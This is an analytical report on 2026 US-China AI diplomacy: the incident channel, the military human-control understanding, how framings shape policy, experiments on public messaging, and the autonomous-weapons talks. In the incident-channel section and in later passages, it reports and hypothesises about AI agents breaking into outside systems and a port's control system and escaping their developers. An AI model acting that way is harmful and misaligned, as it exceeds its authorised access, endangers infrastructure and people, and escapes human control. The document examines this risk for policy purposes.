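On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two sides would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

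This plan frames AI mainly as a shared risk and would require neither country to give up any capability. Exchanging test methods could still be sensitive, because a good test for hacking skills shows which skills the testers consider dangerous and sometimes how to get a model to display them. Officials could more safely start with general procedures, such as how long testers have access to a model and who sees their results.

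Three days later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked visiting Americans for more cooperation on technology and AI. He also opposed the overuse of securitisation, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), and so used the academic term as an accusation.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. New American restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect that day, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

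Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that he gave no details or timetable. Trump was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

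The two remarks can be reconciled, because Trump objected to rules from international bodies and described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". An arrangement between two leaders would leave him free to decide what it means and when to drop it, and he wants the same freedom at home.

Bessent announced a more specific result in a television interview the same day. He said both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

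This understanding would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is less firm than the one from Lima because, VOA reported, no written statement after the talks included it. Bessent also described it in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for human approval would break the first rule but might satisfy the second.

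TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how anyone would monitor compliance or how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds, for example, is "involved" but exercises little judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

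### Did the November exchange take place?

The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, and The Korea Times had interpreted the September promise as referring to that meeting. If that interpretation is right, the promised exchange took place. It led to the "joint guardrails" announcement and the military understanding, but neither came with a published text.

But United Daily News reports that the two governments had confirmed a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. The leaders' public accounts of Shenzhen came a week before that date, so it is still unclear whether the round took place or what it produced. When Bessent described the results of Shenzhen on 20 November, he mentioned the military understanding but no exchange of testing methods. That part of his plan may have been left for the later round.

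### What the incident channel lacks

Suppose an American company's AI agents break into the control system of a Chinese port, as OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Nobody in the US government ordered it, but Chinese engineers see cranes stopping and an intruder using American servers. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A speaker at CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, similarly warned that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

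The channel exists for this kind of night, but the September texts leave out most of what officials would need to know.

The American official would first have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Governments and companies face constant intrusions, so a channel for reporting all of them would soon be useless. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A workable threshold might depend on whether the target was something like a port, power grid or hospital, or on whether the developer had lost control of the system.

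The governments have not said who staffs the channel, so it is also unclear whom to call. A treasury official could reach a vice-premier but would need help explaining what the agents were doing. A call from a military officer might cause alarm even if it was meant to reassure.

The texts also don't specify what should happen after a warning. The United States might have to identify the model, hand over records of what the agents did and order the company to shut them down. China might have to hold off retaliation while its engineers investigated. Without evidence, China would have little reason to believe a warning, because a government that had attacked the port on purpose would also call it an accident. But full records could show Chinese officials how the agents got in, and American agencies might want to keep that method secret.

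The US government might also not know about the break-in, because private companies build and run most frontier models. A useful agreement would therefore need domestic rules that make companies report such incidents quickly.

Even a perfect channel would deal with accidents only after they had started. Neither text limits what a company may build next, or requires it to stop training a more capable model after its agents have attacked a port.

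### Comparison with nuclear and military hotlines

Journalists quickly compared the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a pair of text terminals, so each side received a written message that it could translate carefully. The agreement that established the hotline specified its routes and equipment.

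A less famous 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a better model for AI because it set out what each government had to do as well as how to make contact.

| Arrangement | When to use it | Who is at each end | What the parties must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | In an emergency, as the leaders judge it | Heads of government | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly |
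| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | After an unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | The two governments, using the hotline when urgent | Notify the other side at once and try to make the weapon harmless |
| US-China military maritime talks, since 1998 | At regular meetings about encounters at sea and in the air | Military officers | Review how both sides apply agreed rules of behaviour |
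| US-China AI channel, 2026 | After an "AI incident", which the texts do not define | Not announced | Nothing specified |

AI is also a harder case than nuclear weapons. A government knows which nuclear weapons it owns and can usually tell when one is missing. It may not know that a company's agents have escaped, or that a criminal is running a copied model in a third country. The Soviet Union and the United States could also name the event they feared most, whereas the danger from AI could be anything from a false market order to a blackout.

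Another risk is that one side could suspend a channel in protest, making it unavailable when tension is highest. China cancelled several military channels with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

By 2026 the military channels were working again. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports maritime meetings in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November, with a crisis-communication meeting in Washington in between. At the September summit, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The AI channel could likewise hold regular meetings, so that the people at each end already know one another when something goes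 wrong.

### A useful first step or a substitute?

A communication channel is useful even between governments that expect to remain rivals, because it costs almost nothing, requires no verification and reduces a danger that neither side wants. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline was also limited at first, and the two countries did not agree to report nuclear accidents to each other until 1971. The channel's supporters can reasonably hope for similar progress, though AI systems are changing much faster than missiles did.

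Chan thinks a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should stay deliberately modest, with technical experts exchanging information about cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a text. Each government could then use what it learned without asking whether the other had given up as much.

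Sceptics think the talks mostly lead to more talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, told bdnews24 that the three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 had served Beijing's goal of "dragging things out". Trump benefits too, because he can point to joint guardrails when legislators demand real ones. The Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. The sceptics' best precedent is the Geneva talks, which Biden's officials also hoped to continue, but the next talks came more than two years later.

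The evidence does not show that the channel displaced a stronger agreement between the two governments. Trump had rejected a slowdown before Xi arrived, and Xi's offers did not include limits on China's own developers, so no such agreement was available. The sceptics' argument about domestic politics is more persuasive, because an announcement with no content could weaken the case for laws that would bind companies whatever Beijing does.

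Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their governments agree on what counts as an incident and name the officials who will answer, the channel will start to resemble the early nuclear arrangements. Another promise of future talks would support the sceptics' view.

### What unofficial dialogues contributed

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while their governments were silent. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. One participant told Brookings (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that the political relationship has always been an obstacle. Another group, which met in October 2025 to discuss the digital economy, agreed in a text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) that AI creates systemic risks no single country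 can address alone. The scientists' dialogues that began near Oxford in 2023 had gone further by proposing red lines.

It is hard to show that any of this changed official policy. By 2026, officials in both countries had their own reasons to worry about hacking, and the United States had sought human control over nuclear weapons before it became a joint position. The clearest contribution was that when the governments resumed talks, they could draw on people who had already argued about the same dangers with their foreign counterparts.

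Unofficial groups could now help fill in the details missing from the September texts. Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Retired officials and engineers could rehearse the break-in at the port without committing either government or revealing real weaknesses. They could also draft a standard first message stating which system is involved, whether its developer still controls it, and what is being done to stop it.

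## Do framings change policy, or only justify it?

Showing that a framing changed policy is as hard as showing that an unofficial dialogue did. Officials may restrict a technology because they have come to see it as dangerous, or they may decide to restrict it for other reasons and then look for a description that will win support. Their speeches could be identical in both cases.

A framing changed policy if a government would have acted differently had its officials described AI differently, even with the same technology, interests and election results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this kind of claim when it says that expert warnings in 2023 "triggered rapid political action", including the Bletchley summit. The warnings did come before the summit, but ChatGPT came out before either and could have caused both. Rishi Sunak also had a domestic motive, since he wanted Britain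 to become the home of AI safety regulation.

The table sets out the main explanations, with a case from recent policy that fits each one and a case that doesn't.

| What drives policy | What we would expect | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Policy changes when officials accept a new description | Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when it became a security institute | Washington loosened and then tightened chip controls in 2026 while calling China the rival throughout |
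| Commercial interests | Policy follows what large companies ask for | The Trump administration opposed state AI laws, as the companies wished | The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models |
| Military interests | Governments avoid limits on what their armed forces want | The EU's AI Act exempts military systems | The Pentagon moved to label a leading American AI supplier a risk |
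| New capabilities | Policy changes soon after a striking demonstration | Washington began reviewing models after Claude Mythos | The extinction warnings of 2023 preceded most of the frightening demonstrations |
| Domestic politics | Policy changes with the people in power | Trump cancelled Biden's executive order | Export controls on chips survived the change of president |

Several of these causes can work together. For example, a new model may alarm officials, and their existing view of China then influences how they respond.

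### What evidence could separate the explanations?

The best evidence would be internal records of the decision, such as memos, early drafts and minutes. If a draft rule already contained the final measure before anyone mentioned China, the national-security framing probably only justified the measure. Historians have such records for the atomic talks of 1946, but governments have released very few for AI.

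Comparing countries can also help. Officials in Tokyo and New Delhi knew about the same powerful models as officials in Washington, but mostly described AI as a source of growth and did not order developers to withhold models. This is weak evidence that framing, rather than the models' capabilities, explains the difference in policy, because neither government hosts a leading American laboratory that it could give orders to.

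Counting words in policy texts can't show whether a framing changed a policy or only justified it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* traces differences between American, European and Chinese policy to each government's institutional logic, but commercial interests could have produced the same texts. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* analysed 44 academic, policy and media documents and concluded that their competing narratives shape regulatory priorities. The documents record those narratives but don't show what officials would have done without them.

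Legal requirements also affect the words officials use. A Commerce Department official who wants to use a national-security power has to cite national security, whatever the real motive. Counts of the phrase would therefore reflect the statute's requirements as well as officials' beliefs.

But a justification can have effects of its own. If officials had described Anthropic's models in June 2026 as unsafe consumer products instead of a national-security problem, they could not have used export law and would have had to find another power or ask legislators for one. Even if the framing did not make officials want to act, it helped determine which department acted and how openly.

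### Do extinction stories distract people from other harms?

Researchers can test framings on the public by giving randomly chosen groups different messages, which is much harder to do with governments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

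Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

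| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after adjusting for the number of tests.

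The stories made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, though the effect was not significant after adjustment when the third study measured this worry on a ten-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else. A fall of 0.42 in the second study looks like distraction and narrowly missed significance, but it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm.

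This is good evidence that individuals have room for both concerns. However, people answered soon after reading, and a ministry, unlike a reader, has to divide a limited staff between issues. An official who spends the year on runaway AI can't spend it on biased hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

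### Which messages move people?

Fear of extinction seems to be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Respondents repeatedly picked the best and worst of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

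This method ranks messages against each other, so a message could persuade many people and still finish last. A British trial in March 2026 handled this problem better by randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms. According to the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab found that environmental harm scored 100 on its index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Both tests took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less remote.

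Politicians may respond differently. The same post reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, so their support has not been enough to produce one either.

There is much less evidence on treaties. The closest direct comparison of national-security, race and common-humanity messages is an American experiment in GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group read a security official's argument for staying ahead of China. Two others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these two groups also read a quotation from Elon Musk, and the other read one from Stephen Hawking, who appealed to the good of all people.

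Only the Musk version had a clear effect, a 27 per cent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation with China. The two warnings were so similar that the speaker, the wording or chance could explain why only one worked. Respondents' views on military investment and on cooperation were almost unrelated, so many saw no need to choose between them.

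Newer tests are small and inconsistent. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, people who read about a possible American strike on China put the chance of mutual laboratory inspections within 100 years at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the control group. These estimates measure expectations rather than preferences, and 38 per cent of those who read the scenario authorised the strike. *Mikko's shortform* describes two experiments with 79 people in total, one of which used a similar scenario. Neither significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, which were already very favourable.

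The race framing may not push people away from treaties. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and that most of them supported a binding international agreement for that reason.

*The AI Safety Majority*, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found 59 to 78 per cent support for federal oversight across eight questions, with national-security testing lowest. But some of the questions described different policies, so the gap doesn't show that security language reduces voters' support.

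### Does public opinion reach policy?

A message that changes many people's minds may still have little effect on government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented AI rules. Respondents chose safety-first rules 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first rules. The preference was strong in the United States but too weak in China to be statistically significant.

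Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and private companies, matches public preferences least well of the major powers' approaches. If so, the framing that prevailed in Washington did not do so by winning over voters on safety. It may have reflected their wish for American leadership in AI, which 72 per cent of Americans rated at least 6 out of 10 in importance in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

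Public opinion also varied in line with national interests. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, perhaps because their countries have the most to lose from outside control.

### Does talk of catastrophe serve the leading companies?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many treated AI as a humanlike rival or calculated tipping points from speculative assumptions, while few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that this way of thinking already shapes policy and draws attention away from present harms.

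*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that fears of extinction help justify leaving control of the technology to a few people. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Agar and Vilaça, in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (2025), accept that superintelligence is possible but worry that fear of it could draw attention away from climate change. They argue that people have a "finite pool of worry" and that killer machines from films may use up too much of it.

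The review by Bareis and colleagues is more convincing about the academic papers than about policy. Their main American example is a California bill on catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed. They also say that Silicon Valley figures' ties to Trump and Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Trump called an AI takeover a hoax.

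*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and that investment would have to draw attention away from current harms. The paper finds a simpler explanation for the first step: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction.

The companies' requests also fit the critics' account poorly. When they asked Washington for lighter rules in 2025, they talked mainly about China. Abiri argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Britain's institute also dropped bias from its agenda under a security framing, not an existential one. Critics who want more attention to present harms may therefore have more reason to worry about the national-security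 framing than the existential one.

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 weakened the charge that loss of control is pure speculation. They don't show that AI will cause human extinction, and the point about corporate power still stands. A company can be right about a danger and still propose rules that serve its own interests, such as requiring tests that only large developers can afford.

### What happened to the campaign against killer robots?

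The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a longer test of alarming language. It began in 2012 and sought a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Almost 200 organisations eventually joined and more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates supported it, but after ten years there was no treaty.

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, describe the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as a case of over-securitisation. The campaign brought in many kinds of supporters and deepened the sense of danger, partly with science-fiction imagery. Both steps attracted attention, but they also blurred what the campaign wanted to ban and made the campaign easier for opponents to dismiss.

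Defining autonomous weapons is a problem. A landmine kills without a human decision at that moment, and some air-defence systems can fire by themselves. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours and then attack a radar. Solovyeva and Hynek say that these weapons follow a script, and reserve the term "autonomous weapons" for systems that can select human targets and adapt to their surroundings. A broad ban could outlaw defences that armies already use, while a narrow one might cover very few existing weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek share the campaign's ethical goals but recommend a quieter expert debate and a less ambitious first agreement.

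Campaigners instead blame the negotiating rules for the lack of progress. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign, accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. It also says autonomous weapons are no longer hypothetical, citing growing reports of their testing and deployment. One campaigner it quotes still speaks of "existential dangers".

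Earlier weapons bans partly support this reply. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded by negotiating outside the convention, where willing states could go ahead without the others. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. But members of the convention banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, when few armed forces depended on them. The military value of autonomous weapons is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than either the consensus rule or the rhetoric.

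The campaign's aims have also become more precise. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. This progress fits Solovyeva and Hynek's advice, although the spread of the weapons could also explain it.

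The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

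A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The campaign had therefore persuaded most states, but not every state whose consent the convention requires. A treaty without the main military powers would still leave many of the weapons uncovered.

### Could governments regulate AI like aircraft or medicines?

Desecuritisation would return AI to ordinary law, like the law that governs aviation and medicines. An aviation regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, investigators study accidents, and officials can ground a whole fleet. A medicines regulator requires trials before a drug is sold and can withdraw it later.

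Mueller wants rules for particular uses of AI instead of one system for a supposed general intelligence. Malone's summary of Mueller's article gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with AI copyright. These specialists can recognise mistakes in their field. Ordinary regulators usually have to publish their reasons, and companies can challenge them in court, but Anthropic received no detailed explanation in June 2026.

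Ordinary safety law can be strict and can work between rival countries. In March 2019, after two crashes, China's aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and the American regulator followed two days later. Neither regulator had to call the aircraft a threat to national survival to ground it.

Critics see several gaps. Rules for each sector can miss a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector, the weakness experts found in Australia. Product law usually applies when a company sells something, but an AI agent can escape from a laboratory before its developer releases it. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody should plan to learn from a catastrophe. A domestic regulator also can't inspect a secret military project in another country.

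Quiet technical rule-making also favours people with the resources to attend every meeting. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that AI companies and their allies had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, outnumbering other groups by 8.7 to 1. Public alarm can correct that imbalance. American drug law, the model for calm regulation, became much stricter in 1962 after the scandal over thalidomide, which had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

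Most AI products don't need to be treated as security matters. Governments could leave hiring software and medical chatbots to ordinary regulators, and give a separate body the power to inspect frontier laboratories before they release a model. If officials also needed secrecy or emergency powers to deal with a dangerous model, the law could make those powers expire after a few months unless legislators voted to renew them.
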